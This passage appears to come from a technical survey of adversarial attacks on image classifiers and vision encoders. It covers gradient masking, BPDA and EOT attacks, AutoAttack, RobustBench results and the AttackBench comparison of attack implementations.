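Fine-tuning the encoder did not remove the risk. The average attack success rate stayed between 84% and 100% on six fine-tuned encoders, and Lei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed the encoders' weights very little. However, the six did not include W-MSE or MoCo v3, two of the most resistant encoders in the main test.

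Using a different encoder from the one the attacker trained against gave uneven protection. A generator trained against the SimCLR encoder succeeded on an average of 81% of images across eight other encoders, but on only 20% for one of them. A generator trained against the SwAV encoder averaged 56%, with a low of 4%. These encoders shared an architecture and training images, so attacks may transfer less well between encoders that differ more.

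Most of these tests measure whether one attack method works on several tasks, not whether a single altered image does. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) gives examples of the same altered image tested on two tasks. It attached linear heads for classification and segmentation to DINOv2, a widely used image encoder. The perturbations had a root-mean-square size of about 1% of the brightness range. Attacks on the classification loss changed the label but left the segmented outlines almost intact, and attacks on the segmentation loss failed to change the label in three of six images. Attacks on the representation damaged both tasks, though attacking a task's own loss damaged that task more.

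*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) extends the evidence to captioning, image and text retrieval, and depth estimation. The attack targets attention, the mechanism that transformers such as CLIP's use to combine information from different parts of an image.

One altered input is therefore most likely to mislead many systems if they use the same encoder with few changes and the attacker only wants to disrupt them. Making them all give a chosen answer is harder. With the MoCo v2+ encoder, the weakest combination in the table reduced the classifier's accuracy to 14%, but the classifier gave only 27% of the images the threat image's label.

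### Measuring success without labels

A distance between representations means little on its own. If all of an encoder's outputs are multiplied by 10 and the weights of every linear head are divided by 10, each ℓ2 distance grows tenfold but the heads' outputs stay the same. The choice of distance measure also affects how well the attack works. Lei and colleagues replaced ℓ2 distance with cosine distance, which ignores the length of a representation, and the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the encoder and dataset. With a contrastive loss, the success rate was about 10%, no better than chance with ten classes.

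Judging success by a later task avoids the scaling problem, but the result then depends on the task. For the MoCo v2+ encoder and the same pair of datasets, Lei and colleagues report success on 27% of images in classification and 99.9% in retrieval. The retrieval score is based on the ten closest images, which may make success easier.

The model that reads the codes can also be wrong. When Kos and colleagues attacked a classifier of latent codes with 4 as the target, it labelled every altered digit a 4. But when they decoded the images, encoded the results again and classified the new codes, none counted as a 4 and most looked like 5s. An attack that instead matched the code of a real 4 succeeded by the same test on 76% to 98% of images, depending on the original digit. With a randomly chosen 8 as the target, the success rate was zero for every original digit, but using the average code of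 all the 8s raised it to between 12% and 100%.

Of the autoencoder papers that Mohus and Li reviewed, 60% used distances, 56% counted successes and failures, and some did both. In *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018) developed a numerical measure that agreed well with their visual judgement of the attacks. They used it to compare three VAEs on digits, house numbers and faces. DRAW, which builds its output in several passes and uses attention to focus on one part of the image at a time, was the most resistant.

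## Defences that spoil the gradient, and how attackers adapt

A defence can stop gradient attacks without moving the decision boundary, by leaving the attacker with a gradient that is zero, random or wrong. Defensive distillation had this effect, as did the flat regions of the PDF detectors, but attackers who searched differently still found adversarial examples. This effect, called gradient masking, makes robustness hard to measure, because accuracy stays high whether the network resists the attack or the attack lacks a useful gradient.

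### How an attack gets stuck

Masking has several causes. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image as a JPEG. Others process each image randomly, so a gradient computed on one run may be wrong for the next. A saturated output, with a probability very close to 0 or 1, barely changes with the input. The gradient through a long chain of operations is a product of many derivatives, which can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

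Suppose a model computes the average brightness m of a 1,000-pixel image and feeds z = 1000(m − 0.5) into a sigmoid function to get the probability of class A:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

An image with m = 0.6 has z = 100. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.15. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each pixel is −(1 − σ(z)), or about −4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Its sign is correct, so a sign step would work in exact arithmetic. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(100) to exactly 1, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack leaves the image unchanged.

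Random restarts don't help, because the computed gradient stays at zero until m falls below about 0.517, and random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, typically shifting m by only about 0.003. Yet lowering every pixel by 0.11 brings m to 0.49, where the probability of class A is only 0.00005. An attacker who differentiates z instead of the loss gets a gradient of 1 for every pixel and succeeds in one step.

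### Nine defences from one conference

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose papers claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients. The researchers broke six of those completely and one partly, within the limits each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

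*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) to attack defences that include a step without a useful derivative. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces that step's derivative with the derivative of a similar, smooth function. Many defences clean up the image before classifying it, and the cleaned image has to look much like the original. On the backward pass, the attacker can therefore treat the cleaning step as if it returned its input unchanged, with a derivative of 1.

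For example, a defence might round each pixel to the nearest 0.1. A pixel of 0.63 becomes 0.6, and a tiny change to it has no effect. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at 0.6 and finds that a brighter pixel would raise the loss. Three steps of 0.01 bring the pixel to 0.66, which rounds to 0.7, so the change reaches the classifier. The substitute derivative is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. If the attacker also uses the smooth function on the forward pass, the attack works much worse or not at all, because it then targets a different model.

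Attackers use Expectation over Transformation (EOT) against random defences, averaging the gradient over many runs before each step. Suppose a pixel's gradient is normally distributed across runs, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. A single run gives the correct sign about 60% of the time, while the average of 25 runs gives it about 89% of the time.

**Changing the search variable.** Some defences run an optimisation loop that replaces the input with a similar image from a generator, a network that produces realistic images. Backpropagating through the whole loop makes gradients vanish or explode. The attacker can instead search over the generator's inputs, so that every candidate is an image the loop should leave unchanged.

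The table gives accuracy under the new attacks. For defences whose papers also combined them with adversarial training, it shows the defence alone.

| Defence | What it does | Data | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
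| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects inputs with unusual neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more probable ones | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a generated one | MNIST | 55% |
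| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on another model's adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD training | Trains on PGD examples | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

The last two defences did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce their accuracy below what their inventors had claimed. The percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the datasets and budgets differ. Defense-GAN was the only defence that the attacks broke partly rather than completely. It replaces each input with the closest image its generator can produce. Some of those images are adversarial, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and fail. The real version finds the closest image only approximately, which makes some attacks fail.

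Several of the original tests had been too weak. Activation pruning had been tested only against single-step attacks. The paper on random resizing reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and dismissed as computationally impossible an attack that covered more of the random choices. EOT then reduced accuracy to zero, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten.

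Thermometer encoding can cancel part of the benefit of adversarial training. With ten levels, it turns a pixel value of 0.66 into six ones followed by four zeros. A network that used this encoding and was trained on attacks designed for it was reported to reach 80% accuracy at ε = 0.031. BPDA cut this to 30%, well below the figure for PGD training without the encoding, because training had made the network resistant only to a weak attack.

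### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect masking:

- **One-step attacks beat iterative ones.** An iterative attack should do at least as well, so it is probably stuck at a local maximum of the loss.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box ones.** A white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- **An attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails.** It could replace the image entirely, so it should always succeed.
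- **Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.** The gradient should be a better guide than chance.
- **A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.** It allows every perturbation the smaller budget did, plus many more.

The thermometer network had already shown the second sign in its inventors' own tests, where adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

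Testers can automate some of these checks. The testing framework *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models partly by looking for a gap of more than 0.15 between white-box and black-box results. But in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, especially for defences that inject random noise, even though some cases of masking show none of them.

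The alternative is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after seeing the complete defence. Designing one takes skill and effort, and a defence's inventors have little incentive to break their own defence.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that doesn't depend on the tester's skill. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

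Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change at that check. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The long early stages explore the permitted region with large steps, and the later stages search around the best point.

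The first Auto-PGD attack uses cross-entropy, which fails on saturated outputs. The second uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and z_y for the correct class, the loss is:

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (z₁ − z₃)

If the logits are 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves it at −0.5, although the same change would make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. The Carlini–Wagner loss, which is the difference between two logits, would go from −4 to −400. Inflating the logits therefore doesn't protect a model against attacks that use the DLR loss. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of this loss and targets up to nine wrong classes in turn.

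The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using straight-line approximations of the decision boundary much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches. It needs no gradient, so it can expose gradient masking that defeats the other three.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and much more computation. They also tested nine randomised models with a version that averages 20 gradients per step. It found lower accuracy than reported for all nine, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

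The table compares Mądry and colleagues' network with four others, each named after its paper's first author. All used CIFAR-10 except Taghanaki's, which used MNIST.

| Network | Reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
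| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Taghanaki | 64.3% | 30.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks gave similar results and beat Square Attack, which uses no gradients, as expected when the gradient is informative. On Pang's network, attacking with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy near its clean level of 93.5%, while the DLR loss reduced it to zero. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero on both Pang's and Atzmon's networks, and on Atzmon's, dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again. Xiao's network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its output discontinuous. FAB failed on every image on this network, and Square Attack did best.

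The choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy loss, switching from the best fixed-step version of PGD to Auto-PGD lowered average accuracy from 54.8% to 54.0% across 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Switching Auto-PGD's loss to untargeted DLR lowered it further, to 48.5%.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test, but some new defences still skip it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites the results on the 49 models but tests its own models with FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner. Skipping AutoAttack can make a defence look stronger than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a module that deliberately avoids non-differentiable steps like the one in Xiao's network. Adding the module to an adversarially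 trained CIFAR-10 network raised accuracy from 49.1% to 58.7% under 20 steps of PGD, but only from 44.3% to 47.3% under AutoAttack.

### The public leaderboard

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack. In early April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Mądry's network has 44.0% robust accuracy in AutoAttack's test at the same budget. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 models on the CIFAR-10 list in July 2026, none published after 2024.

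MeanSparse, the runner-up on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, shows why AutoAttack alone isn't enough. It takes an already robust network and adds a step that removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, which would have put it first. Auto-PGD with BPDA, which gets a usable gradient through the added step, lowered that to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, MeanSparse also lost first place when its accuracy fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack flags its result as possibly too high.

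Randomised defences are harder to rank. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network of coupled oscillators that starts from random states and never trains on adversarial examples. That is higher than the leaderboard's best result, but they measured it with the randomised version of AutoAttack and say the two results aren't directly comparable. When Croce and Hein ran the randomised version, they left out FAB and the targeted DLR loss. On some deterministic CIFAR-10 networks, the targeted loss lowered accuracy by up to 12 points more than the untargeted one.

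### Does reinforcement learning make classifiers robust?

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (June 2026) reported in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* that training a small CIFAR-10 network with reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under PGD from 5% to 56%. The network guesses a label for each training image and earns a reward of 1 if it is right. Half the guesses are drawn from the network's own probabilities, and the other half are uniformly random.

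The loss is −log p(guess) for a correct guess and zero for a wrong one, so only correct guesses produce an update, which is the ordinary cross-entropy update. The method amounts to supervised training that skips examples at random. The networks trained with rewards made 2,000 passes through the data and the supervised networks made only 100, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of longer training.

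The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained versions of both networks learned from FGSM examples.

| Test | Supervised | Reinforcement | Supervised, adversarial | Reinforcement, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| AutoAttack, lowest figure | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
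| ℓ2 examples from the supervised network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |
| ℓ2 examples from the supervised, adversarial network | 7.2% | 7.9% | 5.7% | 22.6% |

The transfer test shows gradient masking in the reinforcement-trained network. Adversarial examples made with that network's own gradients left its accuracy at 48.8%, while those made on the supervised network in the same experiment cut it to 8.3%. PGD therefore misses adversarial examples that exist within the perturbation budget.

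Another warning sign is that raising the ℓ2 budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowered the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy only from 71.2% to 69.1%. The attack also looks weak in general, since it left even the undefended supervised network with 53.9% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Rony and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner attack had left a different undefended CIFAR-10 network with 0.2% accuracy at that budget.

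Zou and colleagues explain that PGD stalls on the reinforcement-trained network because the steps partly cancel. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about −0.2, compared with about 0.8 on the supervised network, where they pointed in similar directions. The reinforcement-trained network's advantage almost disappeared under ℓ∞ PGD, which uses only the gradient's signs.

The gradient-free test is less informative than it seems. Zou and colleagues report 12.0% and 11.6% for Square Attack, but their AutoAttack figures never rise from one attack to the next, and FAB's always equal those of the attack before it. This suggests that each attack ran only on images that had survived the earlier ones. If so, the paper has no separate result for Square Attack. The paper also gives AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming a norm. The supervised network did better against AutoAttack than against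 ℓ2 PGD, so the two tests probably used different budgets. Even so, the two networks did almost equally well against AutoAttack.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more credible improvement, which persisted under AutoAttack and transfer attacks. Gradient masking still inflates some of the results. The combined network had 48.6% accuracy under an ℓ2 PGD attack using its own gradients, but only 22.6% on adversarial examples transferred from the supervised, adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, the advantage under AutoAttack shrank to about one point, with lower clean accuracy. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning alone does not remove adversarial examples, and that attacks designed for their networks may reveal more weaknesses.

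### Raising the attacker's cost

Zou and colleagues argue that their method is still useful because it forces attackers to go beyond standard PGD. But the defender needed about 300 minutes on one graphics card to train the reinforcement-learning network, while an attacker could train the supervised surrogate that defeats it in about 20. Athalye and colleagues reject the argument more generally. They do not consider a network more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

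Defences that make attacks take more effort are easier to justify when the defender can limit the attacker's resources. A company can't control how long someone computes on a stolen model, but it can limit how many queries its own service answers. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence for this situation. The service returns slightly false class probabilities, chosen so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't fall.

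If the false gradient differs from the true one by an angle θ, a small random change appears to have the wrong effect at least θ/180° of the time. At 50°, which is close to many of the angles measured on ImageNet images, an attacker would wrongly accept or reject about 28% of such changes. With at most 1,000 queries per image, the defence cut the success rate of an ℓ∞ Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 network from 99.4% to 30.7%. It cut the success rate of a gradient-estimating ℓ2 attack from 82.7% to 0.9%.

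Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on a vision transformer, and the better one succeeded on 30.1% of ImageNet images. Success rates against two competing defences were higher, at 36.2% and 40.5%. Honest users receive the same false probabilities as attackers. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to an image's class probabilities added up to 0.58 on average. The defence also does not protect against attackers who use only the predicted label, which it never changes, or against those who prepare their adversarial examples on a surrogate.

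## AttackBench: 102 attack implementations on equal terms

A weak attack can make a defence look strong, so anyone testing a defence needs to know which attacks work best. This is rarely clear from published comparisons, because nearly every new attack beats its predecessors in its inventors' own tests. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran 20 gradient attacks under the same conditions in *AttackBench*. They included every version they could find in the inventors' code and in six software libraries, 102 implementations in all.

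### Why published comparisons mislead

Researchers test their attacks on different models and measure success differently. Papers on fixed-budget attacks usually report how many inputs the attack succeeds on at one budget, such as 8/255. Papers on minimum-norm attacks report the mean or median perturbation size, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

Researchers also give attacks different amounts of computation. Setting the same number of steps for every attack doesn't equalise it, because some attacks call the model twice per step while others restart several times or search for their own settings. The same problem affects tests of defences. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports results from AutoAttack with 40 steps instead of 100 and without FAB, one of its four attacks. The resulting accuracies were about 0.5% higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. The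 paper's models all faced the same weaker test, so readers can compare them with one another but not with the leaderboard.

The code can matter as much as the method, and it may explain part of DeepFool's poor showing in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

### The common test

The benchmark uses five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, including one undefended network for each dataset. The defended networks include several trained adversarially and Xiao's network, whose gradients are masked. Cinà and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 ImageNet images.

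Each attack may use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, forward and backward combined, which allows 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes, stops the attack at the limit and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found. An attack is therefore not penalized if its code returns the last point instead of the best one.

To compare fixed-budget attacks with minimum-norm attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest budget at which each fixed-budget attack succeeds. For ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255, doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success. If an attack fails at 2/255 and succeeds at 4/255, the search tries 3/255 next. All runs in the search share the 2,000 passes.

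### The optimality score

For each attack and model, the benchmark plots robust accuracy against the perturbation budget. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner and leaves a smaller area under it. The benchmark also builds a reference curve from the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each image. With ρ for the model's clean accuracy and ε₀ for the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, the score is:

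optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the reference curve)

Both areas cover budgets from 0 to ε₀. An attack scores 1 if it matches the reference on every image and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and attacks P and Q need these perturbations to fool it:

| Input | P | Q | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
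| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Here ρ is 1 and ε₀ is 4. On the reference curve, robust accuracy is 1 up to a budget of 1, two thirds from 1 to 2, and one third from 2 to 4. The area under the curve is 1 + 2/3 + 2/3, or 2.33. The areas for P and Q are 2.67 and 3. P therefore scores (4 − 2.67)/(4 − 2.33) = 0.8, and Q scores 0.6.

Other measures rank the two attacks differently. Q has the smaller mean perturbation, 3 against 3.33, and the medians are equal. At a budget of 1, P fools the model on one input and Q on none, but at a budget of 4, Q succeeds on all three inputs and P on only two. The optimality score combines all budgets up to ε₀ but does not measure how far a perturbation exceeds ε₀, so P's perturbation of 6 counts the same as a complete failure on that input.

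The reference is the best result among the tested attacks, not a proven minimum. If a new attack fooled the model on input 1 with a perturbation of 0.5, P's score would fall to 0.73 and Q's to 0.55, even though neither attack had changed. The reference is probably least accurate for Xiao's network, because AttackBench leaves out gradient-free attacks such as Square Attack, which did best on that network in Croce and Hein's tests.

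### Scores on CIFAR-10

The table gives average scores, as percentages, over the five CIFAR-10 networks. PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the balance between loss and perturbation size as it runs.

| Norm | Attack | Optimality | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 98.4 | 999 | 999 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 85.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 93.2 | 995 | 995 |
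| ℓ1 | Auto-PGD | 90.9 | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ2 | DDN | 92.9 | 998 | 998 |
| ℓ2 | Auto-PGD | 92.9 | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ2 | DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 40.6 | 256 | 255 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD, targeted | 97.6 | 629 | 584 |
| ℓ∞ | Auto-PGD | 97.5 | 775 | 755 |
| ℓ∞ | BIM | 94.6 | 999 | 989 |
| ℓ∞ | FGSM | 62.9 | 40 | 20 |
| ℓ∞ | DeepFool (Foolbox library) | 46.8 | 129 | 128 |

Targeted Auto-PGD aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result, so it still counts as an untargeted attack. On ImageNet, σ-zero again came first for ℓ0 (99.8) and DDN for ℓ2 (98.6), while targeted Auto-PGD led for ℓ∞ (99.2). AttackBench's two lead authors are among the inventors of σ-zero and DDN, and they have published their code so that others can check the results.

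DeepFool scores badly partly because it stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, whereas DDN keeps shortening the perturbation. On the undefended network, DeepFool's original code used 28 passes per image and scored 67.2 for ℓ2, while DDN used 2,000 and scored 98. DeepFool can therefore still be useful as a quick estimate despite its low score.

The small number of passes doesn't explain the whole gap, though. The Trust Region attack adjusts each step according to how accurate the straight-line approximation has been. On one adversarially trained network, it scored 91.4 for ℓ∞ with 65 passes, while DeepFool scored 59.7 with 123.

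FGSM's lead over DeepFool for ℓ∞ reverses the result in the original DeepFool paper, which compared them on undefended networks. AttackBench helps FGSM by finding a separate budget for each image, but DeepFool still scored higher on the undefended network, with 67 to FGSM's 56.2. DeepFool fell behind on the defended networks, furthest on Xiao's, where it scored 0.9 and FGSM scored 51.8.

Xiao's network also changes FAB's ranking. FAB scored between 96.6 and 98.4 for ℓ∞ on the other four networks but only 0.6 on Xiao's. That one score lowers its average from 97.8, which would rank third, to 78.3, well outside the top five. A tester who knows that a model's gradients are informative may therefore find FAB more useful than its overall rank suggests.

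The Carlini–Wagner attack ran with far fewer steps than usual because the benchmark limited its whole search for the penalty constant to 2,000 passes. The attack's best ℓ2 version scored 96 on the undefended network but averaged only about 82 across all five networks.

### How much the code matters

Different implementations of the same attack can give very different results. The table shows ℓ2 scores on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

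| Attack | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 95.3 (Foolbox) | 23.8 (ART) |
| PGD | 94.9 (TorchAttacks) | 29.4 (AdvLib) |
| FMN | 96.4 (original code) | 48.0 (Foolbox) |
| Auto-PGD | 96.0 (original code) | 54.3 (ART) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.5 (CleverHans) | 68.8 (ART) |

No library was best throughout. Foolbox has the better version of BIM but the worse version of FMN.

A single setting caused such a gap for the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD. The attack's average score on CIFAR-10 was 90.9 with the original code but about 26 with the ART library. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is five in ART and one in the original. The extra starts used up the passes before the search could try smaller budgets. ART's default is therefore a poor choice for this test, not a programming error, and it might do no harm in a test at one fixed budget.

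In other cases, the implementations used different loss functions. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, Auto-PGD scored 97 with AdvLib and 39.1 with the original code. AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio by default, while the original uses cross-entropy. For ℓ2, the paper reports a similar gap, 95.9 against 36.2, though its results table groups the two versions as performing alike.

Some implementations also waste backward passes. The original FAB code and ART's Carlini–Wagner attack compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them. Subtracting the logits first would take only one backward pass.

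Cinà and colleagues also found errors in the code. TorchAttacks' DeepFool crashes if an image's label equals the number of classes, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN can crash during projection. TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD stopped after one forward pass when it ran on batches of images, an error that is harder to notice because it doesn't cause a crash. When it ran on one image at a time for ℓ∞, it scored 98.5, as high as the original code.

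### What the best attacks have in common

Almost all the top attacks normalise the gradient, either by rescaling it to a fixed length or by using only its signs. The size of a raw gradient can vary enormously between models, as defensive distillation showed, so a step that depends on it may be far too short or too long. Normalising lets the attacker set the step length independently of the gradient's size.

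The attacks that ranked first all begin with long steps, which reach the decision boundary quickly, and then shorten them to refine the perturbation. Most use plain gradient descent, and only a few use momentum or the Adam optimiser.

This account is based on comparing complete attacks that differ in many ways, rather than on changing one component at a time. BIM keeps its step size constant within each run and still came third for ℓ∞, so shrinking the steps may be helpful but not essential.

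### Limits of the benchmark

The number of experiments is unclear. Cinà and colleagues report 815, as does the AttackBench website, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 650, with 102 implementations run on five CIFAR-10 networks (510 experiments) and 35 on four ImageNet networks (140).

Some of the low scores also don't fit the definition. An attack that never changes an answer should score 0, but the paper's detailed results give TorchAttacks' Auto-PGD 66 for ℓ∞ on the undefended network, in the batched run that stopped after one forward pass. FGSM fooled that network on 99.8% of images but scored only 56.2. The scores at the top of the ranking are more dependable because those attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

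The benchmark uses each implementation's default settings, apart from changes such as the shortened Carlini–Wagner search. The results therefore show how an attack performs without tuning, but not the best it can do. This matters for attacks such as FMN, whose inventors reported results with settings tuned for each image.

All the targets are image classifiers, and all the attacks aim for any wrong label. The ranking may not hold for malware, where the attacker must keep the file working, or for attacks that need one particular label. The models and test images are also public, so someone could tune an attack to the benchmark or even build the answers into its code. Cinà and colleagues suggest guarding against this with a hidden set of test images.

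### Later rankings

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, recommend σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and Auto-PGD as the most consistent attacks in the benchmark. They warn that a flawed attack could undermine official certification of AI systems, since the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk uses.

None of the attacks in AttackBench matched the reference on every model, so a combination should do better than any single attack. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the optimality score to build such combinations. They start with seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of Auto-PGD, and add random restarts and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. An algorithm then repeatedly gives more passes to whichever attack would raise the average score most per extra pass. Some attacks need only 100 or 200 passes to make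 their contribution, so an equal split would waste many passes.

They chose the combinations using 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model. The table compares AutoAttack with combinations limited to 12,000 passes per image. The standard budget is the one researchers normally use for each norm and dataset, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Models on which the combination at least matched AutoAttack's optimality | Models on which it did so at the standard budget | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack at the standard budget |
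|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack, so AutoAttack remained slightly better in its most common use, ℓ∞ at the standard budget. It also used fewer passes there, at most 6,691 per image on any of the 13 models. The combinations' advantage in optimality may be slightly overstated, because Scionis and colleagues had to estimate AutoAttack's curve by joining its results at ten budgets with straight lines. For ℓ2, however, a combination with only 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality on 12 of the 13 models.

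The same curves show how much the ranking of defences depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. They therefore propose ranking defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary defence that is as robust on each image as the best model in the set for that image.

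Even this ranking depends on the norm. A CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ attacks ranked first of 20 for ℓ∞ but 16th for ℓ2. Another, trained against ℓ1 attacks, ranked first for ℓ1 but 16th for ℓ∞.

A tester can use the curves to reject a weak defence early. More passes can only lower a model's curve, so if a new defence falls below an older one after 4,000 passes, there is no need to continue. If it stays above the older one, the result is less informative, because more passes might still reveal a weakness. Like AttackBench, the combinations contain only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the results are unreliable for defences that mask the gradient.
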